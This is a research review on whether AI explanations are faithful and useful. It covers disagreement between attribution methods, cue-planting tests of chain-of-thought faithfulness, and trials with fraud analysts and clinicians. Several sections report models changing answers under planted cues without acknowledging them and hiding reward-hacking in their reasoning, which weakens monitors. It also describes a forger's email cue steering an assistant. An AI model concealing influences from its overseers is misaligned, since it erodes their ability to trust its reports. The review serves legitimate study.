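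If the bank refuses a payment because it doubts that Ana authorised it, the bank could show her the payment and ask whether she meant to make it. She could answer without knowing how the model arrived at 70. But if the bank suspects that somebody has deceived her, her confirmation won't help much, because she would sincerely confirm a payment to the forger.

Checking the action doesn't help with a refused loan either. The applicant already knows how much they asked for and that the application was theirs. They want to know why the lender refused it.

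## Do stated reasons match what produced the decision?

Ana's third check, whether the stated reason produced the decision, is the first question on which the four views differ. A published rule passes almost by design, because the rule determines the decision. People who would rather check the action can treat a faithful reason as a bonus. For post-hoc explanations and self-explanations, the answer has to come from experiments and proofs, and there are now many of each.

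### Two explainers, two reasons

A bank could run both LIME and SHAP on Ana's declined payment and get different answers about what mattered most. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at American technology and financial firms, and 21 had run into this. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

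To measure the problem, they took the $k$ features that each method ranks highest and calculated the share that both lists contain:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

If one list is "new payee, hour, amount" and the other is "new payee, device, amount", the agreement is two out of three. Stricter versions also require a shared feature to have the same position in both lists, or to move the score in the same direction.

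Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for explaining a model's predictions. When the methods explained a neural network's predictions about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs gave some defendants feature rankings that tended to run in opposite directions. The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 features than on the reoffending data, which had seven. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position, but on images, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

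Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features. The model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six on average. LIME and SHAP agreed only weakly on the order of the features, which matters because banks usually take their reason codes from the top of the list.

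Defenders of these methods reply that many of the conflicts are only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that different methods often calculate different quantities, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. Ana's payee got 35 points or none depending on the comparison payment, and both figures were correct. On this view, a disagreement is a reason to check what each method measured before drawing any conclusion.

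Some instability is also hidden from customers. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) recoded people's ages from exact numbers into bands. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, SHAP's shares changed a lot while the decision stayed the same. But the top three features also stayed the same, so a customer who saw only those would not have noticed the change.

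This is a good defence for an analyst who can look up what each method measured, but Ana sees "new payee" on her screen with no explanation of what was measured.

### Two models, one decision

Explanations can also disagree when everyone uses the same explainer. Suppose another bank's model starts every payment at 10 points, adds 20 for a new payee and 35 for the night, and declines at 50. Ana's invoice scores 65 there and the other three kinds of payment score 10, 30 and 45, so the two banks would make the same four decisions. But SHAP would correctly identify the hour as the main reason at the second bank and the payee as the main reason at the first.

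Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens by making 93,510 comparisons between models that agreed on their predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of these comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the conflicts came mainly from pairing different types, such as a collection of decision trees with a weighted sum. Thackshanaramana also argues that more data won't remove the disagreement if features matter in combination, as the payee and the hour do at Ana's bank, because a weighted sum can't represent the combination.

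SHAP should give different reasons for models that work differently, so these results don't count against it. But they show that Ana can infer little from a reason that sounds right. "It was the hour" and "it was the payee" both fit the decision, and she would need to know which model her bank runs to tell which was true.

### What a correct set of shares leaves open

Even a correct explanation of the right model may leave out what Ana wants to know. The table compares her bank's model with a stricter bank's. Both decline any payment that scores 50 or more.

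| | Ana's bank | A stricter bank |
|---|---|---|
| Known payee, by day | 10 | 10 |
| Known payee, at night | 20 | 50 |
| New payee, by day | 30 | 60 |
| New payee, at night (Ana's invoice) | 70 | 70 |
| SHAP's share for the payee | 35 | 35 |
| SHAP's share for the hour | 25 | 25 |

If Ana waited until noon, her own bank would approve the payment, but the stricter bank would refuse it again because it refuses any payment to a new payee, whatever the hour. The shares are 35 and 25 at both banks, so she can't tell from them which kind of bank she is dealing with.

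Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods, including SHAP, that are complete (the shares add up to the score) and linear (the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations). For models as flexible as neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at working out how the model behaves, even on practical questions such as what a person could change to get a different decision.

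The proof shows only that these methods can fail, so an explanation of a particular bank's model may still be informative. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that once someone has a definite question, running the model several times can work better than many complex attribution methods. In Ana's case, one trial run at noon would answer the question.

### When the bank picks the explanation

So far the bank has been trying to give Ana an accurate reason. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when the explainer isn't trying to be accurate. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. For example, a lender that expects a discrimination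 complaint would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use to support it.

Such a lender can choose the explainer, the explainer's settings, the group of people used for comparison, and the model, from among equally accurate ones. On a standard set of German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. In an example where two common types of model made the same decision, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. A lender could therefore tell an applicant something true about their savings and leave out an embarrassing counterfactual.

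Bordt and colleagues note that researchers have also made explanation tools hide a model's real basis for a decision. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on such tampering, is that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so an outsider has no standard for showing that the lender chose the wrong one.

That goes a little too far for Ana's purposes. There may be no single correct way to divide her 60 points, but if the model never uses the device, "unfamiliar device" is false, so the third check can still rule out some reasons. A bank and its customer also aren't always opponents, since the bank gains nothing from blocking an honest plumber. Their interests conflict more sharply over a refused loan or over who pays for a forged invoice.

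Bordt and colleagues are more convincing about who should do the checking. An examiner has to be able to run the model to test whether an explanation matches it at all, and an examiner who can do that might as well ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism wouldn't apply to readable models, though they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

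Errors can also arise after the explainer has finished. Pratama and Tseng gave the results for one applicant to a language model, which wrote up the reasons in prose. It described three of the four main factors as raising the applicant's risk, although they lowered it in the results the model was given. This is a single case, and the model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters. But the mistake would be hard to spot, because a feature such as income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants in the study and lowered it for the rest.

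### Planting an influence

Asking a language model for its own reasons removes the separate explainer, but only helps if the model mentions what affected it. Researchers usually test this by planting an influence themselves:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
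3. If the model switches to C, they count it as influenced.
4. They read the reasoning that the model wrote before answering, to see whether it mentions the professor.

For an approver, an equivalent cue might be a line in the plumber's email saying that the bank has already verified the new account.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These figures cover two models that are now old, though many people took them as evidence that written reasoning can't be trusted.

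Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. In 10,276 cases that could be assessed, a model switched to the cued answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning treated the cue as a reason for the answer. A more lenient method accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor suggested", and had three other language models vote on the remaining cases.

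| Model (developer or family) | Acknowledged the cue: strict judge | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (DeepSeek) | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (AI2) | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash (StepFun) | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (MiniMax) | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Qwen) | 68.3% | 98.9% |
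| ERNIE-4.5-21B (Baidu) | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B (NVIDIA) | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B (AI2) | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Model size explained very little of the variation, and models from one family could differ widely, as the two OLMo models did. How often the models acknowledged a cue depended heavily on the kind of cue. By the strict judge's count, they acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time.

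That last figure may be too harsh. Young compared one run with the cue against one run without it, so some answers probably moved to the cued option by chance. In those cases, the test would count it as a failure if the model didn't mention the cue. Chance would matter most for a cue that rarely changed answers, and the earlier-conversation cue accounts for only 650 of the 10,276 cases.

### The judge changes the score

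Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compares three ways of judging the same cases. The models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of cases according to Claude Sonnet 4, 74.4% according to a search for telltale phrases, and 82.6% when the three-model vote was added to that search. The models' rankings also depended on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B coming first under the most lenient and seventh under the strictest.

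The gap was largest in the cases involving the professor, where the lenient method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% and the strict judge in 53.9%. Suppose a model writes, "The professor says C. Let me work it out. Yes, C." It has mentioned the professor, but two sensible readers could disagree about whether it has admitted relying on the professor.

The increase in DeepSeek-R1's result from 39% in 2025 to 74.8% in 2026 therefore doesn't establish that the model became more open. Young used more explicit cues and a different judging standard, and the company may have updated the model in between.

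### What reaches the customer

These scores all cover the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which customers often don't see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had given the cued answer and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the cue.

| Where the cue's words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
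| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen a trace of the cue in about a third of cases. GPT-OSS-120B did well in the previous table because the strict judge read its reasoning, but none of its 819 answers mentioned the cue. When Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the cue in its reasoning, it usually did so in its answer too.

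A word search is crude, since a word like "source" or "evaluation" can appear for other reasons. The prompt also asked the models to pick an option, not to justify it, so some answers may have left out reasons just to be brief. An approver that has to give a rationale might leave out less. But the gap still matters for Ana, because she gets the approver's short public reason. To find out whether those reasons are complete, a company would have to compare them with the approver's underlying reasoning.

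### Cues that arrive in an email

Ana's assistant finds the plumber's invoice by searching her email, so the invoice's contents reach it as a tool result rather than in a message from her. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and asked questions whose answers those preferences might sway. One scenario involved a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. In some versions the information was in the user's message, and in others the same text came back from a tool.

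They also set a higher bar than a mention. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user. From the share of answers that followed the preference and the share of those whose reasoning recorded the decision, they calculated how often a model adapted its answer without recording it:

$$\text{unrecorded}=\text{followed}\times(1-\text{recorded})$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference with no record of the decision in the reasoning.

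All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). The unrecorded share was also 3 to 21 points higher for tool results in every model. Results were generally worse with raw material, such as a browsing history from which the model had to infer the preference, than with a plain summary. Using a second judge from another company changed the absolute rates but not the overall pattern.

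Instructions didn't reliably close the gap between messages and tools. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source, the gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was at least partly because the reasoning covered users' messages less completely. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

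The experiment was about opinions, and an approver deciding on payments may behave differently. But a forger's best way to influence Ana's assistant is through the text of an email, and these results suggest that a model's reasoning is less likely to mention that kind of influence.

### Silence and mention

Young suggests that the gap between a model's reasoning and its answers is a by-product of training, not intentional deception. If developers reward a model only for its final answers, training does not encourage it to report every influence, and it may learn to leave out details that look bad. Gema and colleagues likewise say their results show where the reasoning omits an influence, not that the model deliberately hid it. A cue can also affect a decision indirectly. A note calling the plumber "a trusted long-term supplier" might lead a model to be less suspicious of an odd account number.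 The model would then report, sincerely as far as anyone can tell, that the account number looked fine.

A mention doesn't prove influence either, because a model may repeat a fact only because it was in the request. In the loan, hiring and admissions tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models did, sometimes to call them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers counted such dismissals as mentions because the model had still told the reader about the factor. But a reader can't tell from the dismissal whether the factor was irrelevant to the decision. In the planted-cue tests, the evidence of influence is the change in the model's answer, not what it writes.

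### Reasons can be useful without being complete

Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, hold that written reasoning can still be highly informative for someone monitoring a model even if it doesn't perfectly match the model's internal process. The evaluator METR has argued something similar. Young's figures give this some support, since the reasoning contained words connected with the cue in almost 88% of cases.

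How much the reasoning helps depends on the case. Gema and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot answers that had followed the user's preference. With the reasoning included, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The reasoning had added only 0.01 to 0.02 to its score when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more, about 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition.

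Whether a model reports an influence may also depend on the kind of influence. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That would suit a monitor looking for harmful influences. But a monitor would most want to catch behaviour such as exploiting hints for reward, and Young also reports that when Chen and colleagues' training taught models to do this, the models mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

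Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a deletion changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, a deletion changed the answer 15% of the time or less on all six. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, a deletion changed its answer 0.1% of the time.

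Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning of this last kind "decorative", but a low score can also occur when several reasons each suffice for the answer. If a review calls a film "very, very slow", dull and badly acted, any one of those complaints is enough to make the review negative, so deleting one leaves the answer unchanged even if all three were real reasons. Their experiment with invented reviews suggests that this happens. When the reviews contained conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, three models that had seemed to ignore their reasoning became noticeably more sensitive to deletions, 28% to 35% of which changed the answer.

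These tests are easy to confuse because researchers describe most of them as tests of faithfulness.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two explainers | Whether the reason depends on the method | A factor that both leave out |
| Plant a cue | Whether the model mentions an influence that changed its answer | Influences that nobody thought to plant |
| Delete a sentence of reasoning | Whether the answer depends on that sentence | A real reason that other sentences also support |
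| Predict the next answer, as Mayne and colleagues did | Whether the explanation helps somebody forecast the model's behaviour | A wrong reason that happens to forecast well |

### Changing the fact that the rationale cites

A more direct test for approvals would change the fact given as the reason and see whether the decision changes. If an approver declined a payment "because the payee is new", the bank can resubmit the payment with a known payee and everything else the same. It can do this with thousands of real past payments on a copy of the approver, without moving any money.

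It would need two comparisons. One is to rerun the payments unchanged, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. The effect of the cited fact is then

$$P(\text{decision changes}\mid\text{cited fact altered})-P(\text{decision changes}\mid\text{nothing altered})$$

The other comparison is to change facts that the rationale didn't cite. Suppose the approver declined 1,000 payments and gave a new payee as the reason. When the bank reruns them unchanged, 40 go through, and when it substitutes a known payee, 640 do, so the cited fact has an effect of 60 percentage points. If 500 go through when the bank changes only the device, the approver has been leaving out something that matters almost as much.

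Arcuschin and colleagues have already developed much of the method needed to test this. To check that it worked, they gave a model secret biases and told it not to mention them in its reasoning, and the method detected 85% of them. But they used invented loan applications, and they started with factors that a language model suggested might matter, then dropped any that the tested model often cited. A test of stated reasons would instead start with the cited factors.

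A decision can have more than one sufficient reason, so changing one fact at a time can miss real reasons. At the stricter bank in the earlier table, the approver still refuses Ana's invoice if the bank changes only the payee or only the hour, although both are real grounds for refusal. The bank would have to change both together to see the effect. Some facts also normally occur together. A known payee normally has a payment history, and a record that shows one without the other may confuse the approver in a way that no real payment would. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate factors after checking whether the altered applications had changed more than intended.

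The same test works for payments the approver let through, where a false reason could cost Ana money. Suppose the rationale is "approved because the account matches last year's invoice". The bank can replace the account number with one that doesn't match and run the payment again. If the approver still approves it and gives the same reason, the match did not cause the approval.

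## Do explanations help professional reviewers catch wrong decisions?

A bank could know that all its rationales are faithful without knowing whether they help its fraud analysts. A useful rationale should lead analysts to stop fewer honest payments, approve fewer fraudulent ones, or both. Few studies have measured this with working analysts, and two that did, at the same online retailer, came to different conclusions.

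### Three levels of evaluation

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, sort tests of explanations into three levels, following Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). The least demanding tests use only computation, for example to measure how closely an explanation matches the model. Tests at the middle level involve people but give them a simplified task. In the most demanding tests, people do their own jobs as they normally would, with real data.

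*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead of people to test written explanations of electricity forecasts. The explanations didn't make the models more accurate on any of five tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast was, even though similar explanations had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 in an earlier study for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The results might have been different with people, since a model and a person often disagreed when Hong and Roth gave them the same questions.

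A common simplified task is to predict the model's output, as Hong and Roth's volunteers did. But a fraud analyst can already see the fraud score and has to decide whether the order is fraudulent. Someone who could predict every score might be no better at that. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people's success at using explanations to predict an AI system's output didn't show whether the explanations would help them make a real decision.

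People's ratings of an explanation can be misleading. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients on a computer. Suggestions from an AI system changed their prescriptions, but suggestions with an explanation had no more influence than those without. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them.

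### A first test with fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues ran their test with three professional analysts who reviewed orders for a large online retailer. The retailer's model approves orders with low fraud scores and declines those with high ones, and the analysts judge the orders in between. In the experiment, the analysts first saw only the order details, then the details and the score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. It came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for models built from decision trees.

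| What the analysts saw | Orders | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and explanation | 300 per method | 56.5% to 59.7% | 43.0 to 50.3 seconds |

Half of the orders were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The score made the analysts faster, but they were barely more accurate than chance. Adding explanations recovered 5 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, which seems like a good argument for providing them.

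The result is weak, though. Jesus and colleagues report that the improvement over showing the score alone was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later describe it as significant. The analysts were also most accurate with no help from the model, so a retailer that cared only about accuracy would have shown them neither the score nor the explanation.

The set-up was also unrealistic. Half the cases were fraudulent, which analysts rarely see in practice, and analysts who expect less fraud may approve too many cases. Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, although some cost a retailer more than others.

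### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the earlier researchers, worked with the same retailer and the same three analysts. They used 500 orders per condition, of which 15% were fraudulent, the actual rate among orders that reach analysts. The analysts could now approve an order, decline it, or escalate it if it looked suspicious to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer.

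They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address. If the fake explanations worked as well as the real ones, the content of the real ones could hardly be what helped.

To measure performance, they estimated how much money the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer. If an analyst refuses an honest 100-dollar order, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale, which costs 50 dollars on average. There is also a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future orders would be worth 300 dollars, which costs another 30. The total is 80 dollars. Missing a 100-dollar fraud costs 300 dollars, to cover the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper prints this weight as −3.)

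They then divide the total cost by what the honest orders could have been worth. Each honest 100-dollar order is worth 400 dollars, including the customer's future business. If $R$ is the value of the honest orders refused, $M$ the value of the frauds missed and $H$ the value of all the honest orders, the measure is

$$\text{cost}=\frac{0.8\,R+3\,M}{4\,H}$$

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of 100 dollars each, 85 of them honest. If they refuse 10 honest orders, which costs 800 dollars, and miss 8 frauds, which costs 2,400, their mistakes cost 3,200 dollars out of a possible 34,000, or 9.4%. If they approve everything, the cost rises to 13.2%, even though they are right 85% of the time.

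| What the analysts saw | Cost | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% |
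| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score saved a lot of time, mainly because the analysts escalated fewer orders. Each escalation counted as ten minutes, so the drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Adding real explanations to the score made no statistically significant difference to cost or accuracy, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random features produced a lower cost than any of the real explanations, although that difference could also be due to chance.

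With LIME, the analysts made the highest share of correct decisions but also had the highest cost, so LIME ranks best or worst depending on the measure. They refused fewer honest orders than with the score alone (8% against 12%) but missed more frauds, and a missed fraud costs more than a refused honest order.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With the fake explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the available information much lower. So they could tell the fake explanations were poor, but they did about as well with them as with the real ones, which suggests they weren't relying much on either.

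In interviews, one analyst described checking the explanations carefully, which took time. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense. Several wanted explanations they could easily verify against other parts of the order, and a record of how accurate past explanations had been.

### What the fraud studies leave open

The experiment had only three analysts, although they were all the fraud analysts the retailer employed. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP the first explanation and the fake ones last, so they may have become faster, or better at ignoring explanations, with practice. The researchers chose the cost weights partly by consulting the analysts after the experiment, and another retailer might weight a missed fraud differently.

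The samples were too small to detect a modest improvement. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 orders contain about 75 frauds. By a standard calculation, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference in the share of frauds caught only if that difference was roughly 20 percentage points or more. The results therefore don't rule out a useful benefit, though the analysts caught fewer frauds with every kind of explanation than without one.

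Both studies tested only feature attributions, so they provide no direct evidence about counterfactuals, readable rules or reasons written by language models. They also mostly covered orders the model was unsure about. The retailer automatically approved 82% of orders, and normally nobody would read an explanation attached to one of those. A forged invoice sent to Ana's assistant at noon could easily be approved the same way.

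### Clinicians and a biased model

Medicine has larger trials, including one in which researchers deliberately biased an AI model to give wrong predictions. In that trial, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed the first two patients without AI. For the next six, they saw a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from the biased one. Roughly half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the patient's chest X-ray.

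On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians had lost. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have made the loss slightly worse or reversed more than half of it.

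These explanations made the problem visible by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a highlighted area of an X-ray shows only which part of the image the model used, not how the model interpreted it.

Explanations can also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI system's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

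### Reasons written by language models

Trials published in 2026 have begun to test fluent written explanations instead of bar charts and highlighted images. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most relevant to professional reviewers, in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients. Some worked alone, while others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

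Radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who got the list of five were not significantly more accurate than those working alone.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly this way, compared with 15 when it gave little explanation, so some of the radiologists' gain could have come from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom the advice was equally right or wrong in every group, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right, still found a benefit.

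Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice provide little support for their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little or no explanation. With the list of five suggestions, they followed a wrong first suggestion 80.0% of the time. The list was supposed to encourage them to consider alternatives, but it seems to have made the first suggestion more persuasive.

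Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 non-specialists to predict, with help from GPT-4o, whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed their accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and a further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

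*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its two comparisons. The explanations also didn't measurably reduce how often people overruled wrong advice. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no gain in accuracy from explanations. Its participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although they had become more confident.

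These trials used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because trials with people take much longer than releasing a new model. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and, after comparing the texts, didn't expect very different results, but they haven't tested this on people. A newer model would presumably give better advice, which would make anyone who followed it more accurate but not necessarily better at noticing the model's remaining mistakes.

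Incorrect AI suggestions can mislead even physicians who have had training in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions.

### Better accuracy with fewer errors caught

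An explanation can make decisions more accurate overall while making people worse at catching errors. Suppose an AI system makes the right decision on 90 of 100 payments, and a reviewer follows its advice 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. On average, the reviewer will decide 74 payments correctly and catch 2 of the system's 10 errors. If persuasive explanations make the reviewer follow all advice, right or wrong, 90% of the time, they will decide 82 payments correctly but catch only 1 error.

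| | Follows 80% of advice | Follows 90% of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong advice overruled, out of 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 82 |

Accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, but the reviewer now catches half as many of the system's mistakes. That may be a good result if the retailer only wants more correct decisions. But if it employs the reviewer to stop wrong approvals, the change has made the reviewer less useful, even though it looks like a success in the retailer's figures.

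A trial therefore needs to report separately what people did when the advice was right and when it was wrong. An average effect near zero may also combine a gain in one group with a loss in the other.

### What the meta-analyses find

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. The comparison of AI advice with and without explanations included 7,706 participants. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed the effect as a standardised mean difference, which divides the difference in average performance by how much people's scores vary:

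$$d=\frac{\text{average with explanations}-\text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

The combined effect of adding explanations to AI advice was 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If reviewers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would raise the average by less than one point. AI advice with explanations had an effect of 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

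Even the small effect may be an overestimate. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because they left out participants or reported results selectively, and 0.05 in studies with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the combined effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The type of explanation didn't make a clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag's analysis covers accuracy, not time, confidence or whether people catch wrong advice.

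In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues suggest one reason for the disappointing results. They reanalysed the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which had found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the studies had any conditions in which participants found out the correct answers as they went along. Without that feedback, people could hardly tell when the AI was reliable.

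When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, with a standardised difference of −0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the difference was +0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Marusich and colleagues also told participants whether each decision was correct, and explanations still didn't raise accuracy, though 20 decisions may be too few to learn from.

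Giving feedback to fraud analysts would be harder than giving it to participants in an experiment. The retailer may learn that an approved order was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes the charge. If the analyst declines an honest order, the customer may shop elsewhere, and the analyst never learns of the mistake. The three analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they normally receive periodic feedback on their mistakes, but the experiment didn't include such feedback.

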